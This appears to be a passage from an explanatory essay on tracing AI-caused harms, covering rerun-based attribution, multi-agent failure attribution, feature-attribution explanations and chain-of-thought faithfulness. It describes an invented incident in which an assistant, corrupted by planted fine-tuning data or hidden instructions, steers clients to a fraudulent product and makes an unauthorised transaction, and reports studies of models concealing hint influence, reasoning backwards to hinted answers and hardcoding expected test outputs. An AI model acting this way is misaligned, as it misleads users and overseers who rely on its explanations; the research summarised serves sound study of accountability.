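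A provider can also update or retire a model without notice between an incident and the investigation, so an outsider who gets a harmless answer today has not shown that the answer was harmless during the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record that links an output to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it.

Chance also makes a harm hard to trace, especially with language models, which can give different answers to the same request. Suppose an assistant recommends a fraudulent product in 30 of 100 reruns after reading a corrupted document, and in 10 of 100 reruns without it. If those rates are accurate, at most about 10 of the 30 recommendations would have happened anyway, so the document caused at least about 20. But nobody can tell whether it caused the recommendation a particular client received. Shah (2026)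 uses this kind of comparison in *Causal Agent Replay*, rerunning one step of a failed task under the same random process and measuring how the spread of outcomes shifts.

Investigators can do better if they have saved the random draws as well as the inputs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that these draws are easy to miss. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools fail at random, restored five copies of each and let a fixed script continue from there. The copies of each state always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time, because the snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved and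 restored that position too, every copy matched the original run.

Checking copies against each other would therefore have given false reassurance. Checking only the final grade would have too, because it was the same in every case. The experiment shows that an investigator has to compare a rerun with the original event before relying on the rerun. It contained no AI model, so it does not show how often such an error would change a model's behaviour.

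Finally, even a successful rerun may not be enough for Ana to learn what she wants to know. If the bank changes her postcode and the model then accepts her, the postcode mattered. But the result would be the same whether the vendor had given postcodes too much weight, past lenders had charged her neighbours unfair rates, or the bank's adjustment had distorted a sound model.

### Cause, origin and foresight

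"Tracing the harm" combines three questions, and opacity affects each of them differently.

The argument from opacity is weak when the question is whether the system caused the harm. Anyone who can run the right version on corrected inputs, often enough to allow for chance, can find out without understanding the model how the output would have changed. Together with evidence about what the clerk or doctor would have done in response, this is enough to answer the question. Ana can't do this because of secrecy rather than complexity, and the bank could end the secrecy at any time.

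Opacity is a more serious obstacle to finding out which part of the system's development caused the harm. The direct test is to retrain the model with one decision changed, as Obermeyer and his colleagues did when they trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of medical costs. They had the hospital's data and a model small enough to train repeatedly. An investigator who suspects one batch of documents among the billions used to train a language model can seldom afford to retrain it without them, and has to rely on approximate methods. Even the provider, which has every file, faces this difficulty because of the system's complexity.

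The relevant evidence of whether anyone could have foreseen a harm is old test reports, complaints and warnings. A rerun cannot settle this, because it shows what the system does, not what the vendor knew when it sold the system. Müller distinguishes what someone cannot know from what she merely does not know, so his claim that "I cannot be responsible for what I cannot know" does not excuse every maker of an opaque system. He also discusses the runner Oscar Pistorius, who shot his girlfriend through a closed door and claimed to have believed that a burglar was behind it. Pistorius's sentence depended on what he believed and on what he should have known.

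A vendor that cannot say how its network uses postcodes may still know that postcodes often stand in for ethnic origin, and it can test for this, so not knowing the mechanism is a poor excuse. Deep opacity is a better excuse, as when somebody identifies a bank's customers by combining its anonymised records with a database that appeared years later. The bank could not have predicted the method, but it could have predicted the kind of harm, because people have often identified individuals in data that experts had thought safe to release.

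### Three investigators and one financial assistant

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how much tracing a harm depends on access. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant has standing instructions, a searchable document store, records of past conversations with clients and a transaction tool that policy checks are supposed to guard. Over several weeks it starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody might have planted bad examples in the data used to fine-tune the model, corrupted a document in the store or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read. An update to the model or a weakness in the transaction tool could also be the cause.

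Three parties investigate the harm, each with a different level of access to the system. The provider has what the paper calls white-box access, which covers the inside of the model and the data behind it. The firm has grey-box access, which covers everything around the model. The regulator has black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs.

| | Provider (white box) | Firm (grey box) | Regulator (black box) |
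|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Parameters, fine-tuning data, training settings | Logs, instructions, documents, tool calls, records of the policy checks | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Finding | Planted fine-tuning examples produced the steering | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | The assistant was systematically harmful, but the cause could lie in the model or in its inputs |
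| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

The regulator reaches its finding using a surrogate, a model that imitates the assistant, and later learns that the provider has already updated the original. It can make some progress on whether the assistant caused the losses but almost none on why. Only the provider can connect the behaviour to the fine-tuning data. None of the three findings shows whether anyone should have foreseen the losses. To judge that, the regulator would need to know how the provider had vetted the data.

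The confidence ratings were invented for the story, and the provider's looks too high. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for linking an output to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce, and that investigators should treat the results as indications, not proof. The provider may also have the most to lose from the answer. A regulator would have good reason to check the provider's account, but would need the same access to do so.

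The imbalance gets worse over time as evidence disappears. The paper ranks evidence by how quickly this happens. The contents of the processor's memory may last less than one request. The full text the model received, including any retrieved documents, usually disappears with the request unless somebody logged it. Logs last longer if they exist, the document store changes whenever staff edit it, and the parameters and training data are the most stable. An injured client typically has neither the short-lived evidence, which is available only to those who arranged to record it beforehand, nor the durable evidence, which usually stays with the provider.

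Credit-scoring systems will have to record events automatically once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to them. This should help a firm like Ana's bank find more, but it won't by itself give Ana access to the records. For hospitals, Mui and colleagues recommend preserving the input, the output, the user's role, what the screen showed and the model version. They also recommend that reviewers record missing logs or an unknown version as a weakness to correct. This is sensible because an institution that keeps poor records would otherwise seem to have fewer problems.

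### Which agent failed, and at which step

The firm found that its policy checks had run as configured. If an unauthorised transaction still went through, the configuration may have been at fault as well as the model. Most investigators of AI agents nevertheless look for a single cause.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test for such investigations. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several language-model agents share the work, for example with one planning and another searching the web. An error is decisive if correcting it, with the earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several such errors, the earliest counts as the cause. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their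 labels.

The researchers then asked language models to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. The models identified the agent most accurately when they read the whole log at once, and were right 53.5 per cent of the time. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, but accuracy was only 14.2 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing. On the longest logs, accuracy for the step fell almost to zero. The methods did better in aggregate, since all of them identified the agent that caused most failures in the one hand-built system. An engineer can use that result to help decide what to repair, but a client can't use it to find out what went wrong in her case.

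Newer methods are better at finding the step that caused a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate a mistake from its later symptoms by following it forwards through the steps that relied on it. Using a newer model without such a method helps less. *ReCast* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time, found the right step in 16 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the set of logs.

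Failures can be hard to trace partly because the logs are incomplete. The logs in Who&When record what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21 per cent of the cases cannot be settled reliably for that reason. They built their own collection of 220 failures with complete records and working copies of the systems. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 17 to 30 per cent. Letting the investigating program rerun parts of the task raised it by only three more percentage points.

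| Test | Correct answer to the task supplied? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result for each | In half the runs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built system | No | 74% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues, automatically built systems | No | 67% | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | Yes | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records and reruns | Yes | 67% | 33% |

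These scores measure agreement with a convention for assigning blame as well as skill at finding causes. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it pass. Correcting either mistake would have saved the task. Under the rule in Who&When, the agent that invented the fact is responsible because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the task was still recoverable until the check failed. A program could correctly identify both mistakes and their effects and still be marked wrong under one of the two rules.

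Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished log cannot show whether an error caused the failure or merely occurred in the same run. Checking errors, for example, are also common in successful runs. They want researchers to restore the system to the moment in question, change only the suspected cause and let the system continue. Several methods do something similar. In *CausalFlow* (2026), the program replaces one step with a corrected version, reruns everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if the task then succeeds.

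Replacing one step at a time to see whether the outcome changes is a form of the "but for" test, which has a known weakness when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm. If the scoring model wrongly puts Ana over the cut-off and a separate fraud filter wrongly flags her, replacing either step alone leaves the outcome unchanged, so neither error would be identified as a cause.

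### Degrees of responsibility

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, designed a system for such cases, intended mainly for groups of robots and the programs that command them. Every agent signs its messages, and each message lists the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect it should have. A sealed record makes later changes detectable. After an accident, the investigation proceeds in four steps:

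1. Someone defines the outcome to explain, such as an injury or a ruined batch of goods.
2. The program discards commands whose effects never reached that outcome.
3. It looks for a smallest set of messages, X\*, that would have averted the outcome if they had been different. While testing this, it may hold another set, W\*, at what actually happened. A message that somebody should have sent but did not, such as an order to halt, can belong to X\*.
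4. It reruns the events with X\* changed, and reports the cause only if the outcome, or enough of the risk of it, disappears.

The degree of responsibility for each message in X\* is

ρ = 1 / (|X\*| + |W\*|)

where the vertical bars mean the number of messages in a set. An agent's own degree is the highest that any of its messages receives.

Changing the score alone or the flag alone would not have got Ana the loan, but changing both would have. So X\* contains the score and the flag, W\* is empty, and each has a degree of 1 / (2 + 0) = ½. With three faulty checks, each would have a degree of one third.

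The degrees need not add up to one, so they are not shares of the blame. Suppose the financial assistant could make its unauthorised transaction only because both the model was corrupted and the policy check was too lax. Correcting either would have prevented the transaction, so each forms a set X\* of its own and has a degree of 1. The two degrees add up to 2, so an insurer could not use them as percentages of the bill.

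Audita also separates causing an outcome from being at fault for it. It compares each agent's conduct with duties registered in advance, so it can report that an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or contributed to the outcome without breaking a rule. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

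Audita was tested on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, with some faults planted deliberately. Error was the distance between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. Audita had an error of 0.159 without seeing the correct answers. The best competing method, which averages each agent's contribution over many combinations of agents, had an error of 0.223. Methods that replace one step at a time had 0.408, and a language model that read the log had 0.589. With the smallest of the three language models tested, however, the averaging method was more accurate than Audita.

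In a second test, on simulated robot incidents modelled on 42 public accident reports, Audita made no errors. The method of replacing one step at a time had an error of 1 in accidents with two sufficient causes, which is the error that results from giving each cause a degree of 0 instead of ½. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita identified no culprit, while language models named one every time, even when "none" was an option.

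Du and Chen calculated the true degrees from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, so the perfect score shows only that the program computes this theory correctly, not that judges or victims would accept it. The result for blameless accidents is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how one divides responsibility. On Who&When, whose logs nobody can rerun, a version of Audita that used only the text identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, slightly fewer than ordinary language models did. Audita's advantage therefore comes from reruns and better records rather than better analysis of the text.

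The guarantees that Du and Chen prove rest on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly. This requires fixed parameters, saved random settings and a server that handles one rerun at a time. With a model that another company hosts, the proof becomes a statistical estimate.
- All influence between agents passes through the record. When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination elsewhere, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita still blamed nobody wrongly.
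- Nobody has stolen the keys with which agents sign their messages. Otherwise, a signature does not show who acted.

Ana's bank could meet the first assumption with a small formula on its own computer, but probably not with a hosted language model. The second would fail if the clerk phoned a colleague about her application. Exact calculation also becomes slow because each extra candidate cause doubles the work, and Audita can handle at most about eight in one second. It also doesn't cover harms that build up gradually without a moment when something goes wrong, such as the news feed that erodes trust in a town.

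Audita's record begins when the system goes into operation. It could show that the score and the fraud flag each contributed to Ana being refused a loan, and that the clerk passed both on. It would not show the vendor's decision, years before, to treat three missed payments as a sign that someone cannot afford a loan, because that decision was not a message between agents. Rerunning the events of the day Ana was refused would not reveal it either.

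## What explanation methods show and what they miss

Reruns can show that Ana would have got the loan if the bank had recorded her debts correctly. They don't explain why the bank refused her, because a credit file may hold dozens of inputs and many different changes to it could have reversed the result. Explanation methods summarize such reruns in a form short enough to read. Many of these methods only feed inputs to a model and collect its outputs. For language models, people more often rely on the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

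### Dividing a refusal between income and debt

Suppose the bank's model follows a simpler rule than the earlier formula: it refuses an applicant only if her income is low and her debt is high. Both are true of Ana. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the members and the model's output is the winnings. The share of input i is

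φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. In a common version of SHAP, v(S) is the model's output for a mixed application, in which the inputs in S have Ana's values and all the others have the values of a comparison applicant. The last bracket is the difference that input i makes when it joins S. The fraction weights that difference by how often exactly the inputs in S come before i, if one goes through the inputs in a random order. In other words, one starts with the comparison applicant, switches her inputs to Ana's one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that occurs at i's turn.

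With two inputs there are only two orders. If a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, the result depends on the comparison applicant as follows:

| Comparison applicant | Income switched first | Debt switched first | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, little debt | Income adds 0, then debt adds 1 | Debt adds 0, then income adds 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Low income, little debt | Income adds 0, then debt adds 1 | Debt adds 1, then income adds 0 | 0 | 1 |
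| High income, high debt | Income adds 1, then debt adds 0 | Debt adds 0, then income adds 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row is calculated correctly for the same woman, model and refusal. The explanation depends on which comparison is chosen, much as the degree to which a refusal counts as harm depends on the default.

In practice, SHAP averages over a reference group instead of using one applicant. In a group of 100 past applicants, 50 might have a high income and little debt, 40 a low income and little debt, and 10 a high income and high debt. Income then gets 0.5 × ½ + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, and debt gets the other 0.65. If the bank instead takes its reference group from Ana's own district, where every applicant had little debt and 10 in 100 had a high income, income gets 0.05 and debt 0.95. If the bank based its letter on that group, it would tell Ana that her income hardly mattered, although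 a higher income alone would have got her the loan.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect on an artificial data set with two groups of people. Nearly all of the attribution moves from one input to the other when the reference is the whole data set instead of one group.

The shares are also easy to mistake for degrees of causation. Under this rule, either a higher income or a smaller debt would have been enough to get Ana the loan, so each input passes the "but for" test completely. SHAP gives them ½ each in the top row only because the shares must add up to the difference between Ana's result and the comparison applicant's.

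### Small variations and nearest alternatives

LIME, another attribution method, makes many altered copies of Ana's application, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The formula's weights are the explanation. Whoever runs LIME must choose how far the copies can differ from the original, and this choice can change the explanation. Suppose Ana would escape the rule if she earned €1,000 more a year or owed €10,000 less. If the copies differ from her application by at most €500 on either input, the model refuses them all and neither input gets any weight. If they differ by up to €5,000, some cross the income threshold but none crosses the debt threshold, so income gets all the weight. Debt gets weight only when the range exceeds €10,000.

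A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. To find one, a program searches for the application closest to Ana's that the model would accept. The model would have accepted her if she had earned €1,000 more a year or owed €10,000 less. The income change is smaller in euros, but annual income and debt aren't directly comparable, so whoever writes the program has to decide how large a change in debt is equivalent to a given change in income.

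Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check, since anyone who can run the model can enter the changed application and see whether it passes. But a single decision usually has far too many of them. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a standard set of German credit records with 20 inputs each.

### When the explainer has something to lose

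Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for adversarial settings, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have conflicting interests. A developer looking for a fault in her own model is in a cooperative setting and wants the most revealing explanation she can get. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial one and may want to reveal less, because the applicant could use the explanation against it. People want such explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation serves none of these purposes. But the bank has no incentive to give a true explanation if it can give one that is hard to contest.

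This conflict of interest would matter less if every decision had a single true explanation that an outsider could look for. Bordt and colleagues hold that for a complicated model there isn't one, even for an expert with full access. The bank can then influence the explanation without telling a lie, simply by making choices that somebody has to make anyway:

- The method. Four methods applied to the same model and the same person's record gave markedly different results. SHAP gave a large share to the first of the 12 inputs, while a counterfactual method ranked the ninth highest.
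- The method's settings, such as how far LIME's copies may stray or how the search measures closeness.
- The model. Two models trained on the same diabetes data agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP explained one of the shared predictions differently for each. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that held for one model also held for another, even where both reached the same decision.
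- The reference data, as with the applicants from Ana's district.

A plausible explanation does not show that the model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues trained a model to recognise breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on randomly assigned diagnoses. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

An independent examiner can check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model only if she can send the model test cases. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do that, she no longer needs the bank's explanations, because she can test directly whether the model treats groups differently. The researchers who found the fault in the American health-risk algorithm worked in this way and did not need a post-hoc explanation of any single score.

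The argument is stronger against attributions than against counterfactual explanations. No single test could refute the claim that debt accounts for 0.95 of Ana's refusal, because the figure is right for its reference group. The claim that she would have got the loan with €1,000 more income is either true or false of the model, and Ana can act on it even if the bank picked it from a hundred others. But the bank can still pick the explanation that suits it. If a different postcode would also have reversed the refusal, the bank can mention only income in its letter without saying anything false.

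The model's rule, which is to refuse people with a low income and a high debt, completely explains Ana's refusal, so the claim that no true reason exists also needs a qualification. The shares of ½ and ½, or 0 and 1, conflict only because each pair compresses that rule into two numbers. If a model is simple enough, the bank can state the rule itself, which leaves less room to choose between explanations. Bordt and colleagues expect inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate for this reason, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting.

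The examiner, a regulator with access to the model, can ignore the bank's explanation, but Ana's only evidence is the letter, which comes from the bank and which she cannot check.

Post-hoc explanations are still useful where nobody gains from a misleading one. Bordt and colleagues mention debugging, scientific discovery and, to a degree, medicine. Their medical example is a company that develops a skin-cancer detector together with the doctors who will use it. An engineer at Ana's vendor could compute SHAP values against several reference groups. If the postcode had a large share against all of them, she would have good reason to investigate further by retraining the model without it. A hundred counterfactual explanations would also help her, because each one reveals a little more of how the model behaves.

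Even an honest engineer can explain a model's decision only in terms of the model's inputs. Bordt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that receives a patient's age and blood pressure but not whether he smokes. The explanation might be based on his age, which would accurately describe how the model reached its diagnosis but miss that smoking caused the disease.

### What a faithful chain of thought requires

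Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and it reads like an explanation. Asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres, a model will typically work out that the third side is 13 and add up the three to get 30. The text makes sense, but that does not establish that the model reached 30 in this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They divide this into four conditions:

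- Causal relevance: the written steps matter. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the written reasoning and not from something else. Suppose someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question, and the model answers 32 without mentioning the line. The written steps were not the real basis of the answer.
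- Completeness: the text discloses every critical cause, though it need not describe every internal computation.
- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the relevant law.

Barez and colleagues call the conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. For tracing a harm, it is better to drop the soundness condition altogether. If a loan assistant counted Ana's rent as a debt, a faithful chain of thought would include that mistake, and the bank would want to see it.

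A related definition uses information theory. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require C to be

- sufficient: H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who reads the reasoning can predict the answer with little uncertainty;
- complete: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt adds almost nothing to what the reasoning already reveals about the answer;
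- necessary: changing C changes A.

Completeness fails if part of the prompt influences the answer by a route that bypasses the text. Reading alone cannot establish necessity, because someone has to alter the reasoning and see what happens. These measurements don't always work. One of the measures of necessity that Jia and colleagues tried ranked two models in the opposite order from their other evidence.

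These distinctions matter because people already build systems that rely on the chain of thought being faithful. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, mostly from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In 217 of them, the method or the argument for safety depended on the text reflecting the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

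### Tests with planted hints

To test whether a chain of thought is complete, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint at a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In a 2025 test by Anthropic researchers, summarised by Barez and colleagues, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

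Those models are now old, and results for later ones vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable parameters on six kinds of hint. The share of influential hints that the chain of thought acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and across all the models it was only 35.5 per cent for hints suggesting that the model had already given a certain answer.

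Small differences between such figures mean little, because each figure depends on who or what classifies the text. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers. To Young, this suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The gap could also arise because answers are shorter than the reasoning behind them, or because a keyword search can count reasoning that mentions a hint and then dismisses it. Either way, someone who sees only the answer, as a bank's customer normally would, learns much less.

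The most recent figures concern what models disclose in the answer itself. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions together with a user's suggestion, and told them to end by naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four reruns. It counted as making no difference if the model gave that answer in at least three reruns, or had not followed the suggestion at all.

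Nine of the eleven frontier models credited only 1 to 31 per cent of influential suggestions. The other two, both from OpenAI, credited more of them, but also credited suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent of the influential suggestions and 65 per cent of the others, while GPT-5.5 credited 55 and 23 per cent. Zhou and colleagues score each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it credits and the share of the others it correctly leaves out, so guessing scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini scores (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53 and GPT-5.5 scores (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, the highest of the eleven.

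Suppose Ana's clerk types "I would refuse this one" into an assistant, and the assistant recommends a refusal. The bank has a second opinion against the loan only if the assistant would have recommended refusal anyway, rather than just following the clerk. Based on these results, the clerk could not rely on the assistant's answer to determine whether it had followed her.

Training can help models report what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on examples in which the last line correctly stated whether the answer had depended on the suggestion. All four then did better than every frontier model. One of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.49 to 0.86, though it was still wrong about one time in six. When they instead trained a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 0.74 but its final answers stayed at 0.50. Jia and colleagues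 changed how training updates a model, to discourage it from learning to reach answers in ways that bypass its reasoning. Their models' chains of thought then revealed more of the shortcuts the models took, such as writing a program that passed its tests only because it contained a list of the expected outputs.

### Is an omission a false explanation?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests make chains of thought look worse than they are. A language model does many computations in parallel, so any short text about them has to leave most of them out. A text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being wrong about the rest. Zaman and Srivastava applied other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test, such as replacing the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. Many passed, including more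 than half for some models. They also found that a hint can influence the answer by changing what the model writes in its reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

Their most direct evidence comes from asking the same question many times. If a response omits the hint only for brevity, some other response to the same question should include it. They generated 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint, that chance was close to 90 per cent for one small model but below 50 per cent for two others. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or in a data field, extra attempts made almost no difference for any of the models.

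The objection therefore holds for only some hints. Zaman and Srivastava accept this, and do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful. The dispute is also partly about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be complete, so they would call an explanation unfaithful if it left out a decisive cause. An investigator should side with them here, because Ana would receive one explanation, not 16, and if it left out the one factor that decided her case, it would be little help to her that the rest was accurate.

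### Evidence from inside the model

Hint tests compare a model's text with its behaviour, while some researchers compare the text with what happens inside the network. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another on the way to an output. They used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, they found features that did part of the calculation alongside others that resembled entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

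The model's description was wrong about the cause of a correct answer, and nobody could have discovered this from the text. The model gave that description after answering, so the example doesn't test reasoning written on the way to an answer. Another Anthropic case is closer to a chain of thought. A prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4, but analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards and used an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to the hinted answer.

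Barez and colleagues suggest that such mismatches arise because the network computes an answer by several routes at once, while a written explanation can describe only one of them. The routes are also often redundant. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Parallel, redundant computation makes some unfaithfulness likely in any model of this type, though much of the evidence comes from small models and may not carry over to larger ones.

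Internal analysis is hard to carry out routinely. Barez and colleagues point out that the most detailed methods take a lot of computing power and don't scale well to the largest models, and that even experts find the results hard to interpret. The methods also require access to the model's parameters.

### Harder tasks

Even if a model's chain of thought doesn't affect its answer when it adds 36 and 59, it might affect the answer to problems the model cannot solve without it. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step of its chain of thought, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the outcome. If it carried the error through to a wrong answer, the text had some influence on the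 outcome.

The main model was Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. The error spread to the answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics, which the model mostly got right, 22.3 per cent on general-knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on a collection of hard reasoning problems. Because these tests used different kinds of error, Jia and Mu also compared school problems with a harder arithmetic task, changing only numbers in both. The rate rose from 3.9 per cent on the school problems to 64.5 per cent on the harder task.

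The statistical analysis attributes almost all of the variation to difficulty and almost none to the kind of error, which seems too strong. On the same hard arithmetic, changed numbers spread in 64.5 per cent of cases, while errors in words, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer, spread in at most about a quarter. The general direction looks sound, and a second model showed the same pattern. The pattern was weaker in a third model, which had been trained on reasoning and was less often affected by the errors. Most current models have such training, so the exact figures should not be applied to them.

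Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reached a similar result without inserting anything. They stopped small models before and after each reasoning step and had the models finish the response 50 times from each point. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance of reaching the model's original answer. On hard competition mathematics, almost every response had at least one step that clearly changed that chance, while responses to easier problems often had none.

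A reader can't easily tell which step in a model's reasoning affected its answer. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model checked for a mistake twice, in much the same words. One check had no effect, but the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance that the model would reach its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Du and colleagues used language models to judge which steps were important. These judges did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of what was possible.

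Both studies show that a chain of thought on a hard task influences the answer, but they don't show that it is faithful, because influence is only part of what faithfulness requires. A loan assistant could rely heavily on its written calculation of Ana's debts but not mention that it started the calculation because of her postcode.

### Wrong answers

Harm is most likely when an output is wrong, so it matters whether anyone can detect an unfaithful explanation in those cases. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) examined about 1,300 chains of thought from four small or older models, which human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 340 labelled unfaithful, 233 (69 per cent) led to a wrong answer. Annotators had labelled the reasoning unfaithful for 45 per cent of the wrong answers and 14 per cent of the right ones.

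Angdembay and colleagues then tested several automatic detectors. They scored each by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen unfaithful text as more suspect than a randomly chosen faithful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas based on removing steps, on changes in the answer along the way, or on whether each step follows from earlier ones | 0.63–0.67 | Not detectably better than guessing |
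| A language model that reads the text | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Not all the formulas worked as intended, even on correct answers. The standard formula gives a text a higher faithfulness score if removing its steps changes the answer, but faithful texts with correct answers scored lowest, perhaps because a model that has really solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing. The figure in the table therefore treats lower scores as a sign of greater faithfulness.

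Du and colleagues trained models specifically to find the important steps, and these models did well on wrong answers and poorly on right ones. This looks like the opposite result, but finding the step where a solution went wrong is a different task from judging whether the text describes the real cause, and a mathematical error is often visible in the text.

Doubts remain about the 69 per cent as well, so the reason for the fall in the detectors' performance is less certain than the fall itself. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured unfaithfulness by how much each step depended on earlier text that did not logically support it. By this measure, unfaithfulness was correlated with the model's uncertainty about its answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was correct. The human annotators could not see inside the models either, and people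 may be quicker to call an argument unfaithful when it is confused and its answer is wrong.

A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. So if it ran such a detector on a loan assistant's reasoning, it would not know whether a given refusal was a case where the detector works fairly well or one where it barely works.

### From an output to a harm

All of these methods explain a model's output, but harm also depends on what people do with that output. If the bank had set a higher cut-off or the clerk had overruled the score, Ana would not have lost the flat, but a complete and faithful explanation of why the model put her risk at 20 per cent would be the same.

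To include the clerk, someone would have to ask whether she would have decided the same way without the score, as Zhou and colleagues asked of language models. A note in the file that she "agreed with the assessment" does not show this, just as an assistant's agreement with a user does not show that it would have reached the same view on its own.

The explanation may also affect what the clerk does. Barez and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. If the clerk's screen shows a fluent paragraph about Ana's finances next to the score, she may see less reason to open the file and notice that one debt appears twice. The explanation would then be one of the causes of the harm.

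## Who answers for the harm and who must prove it

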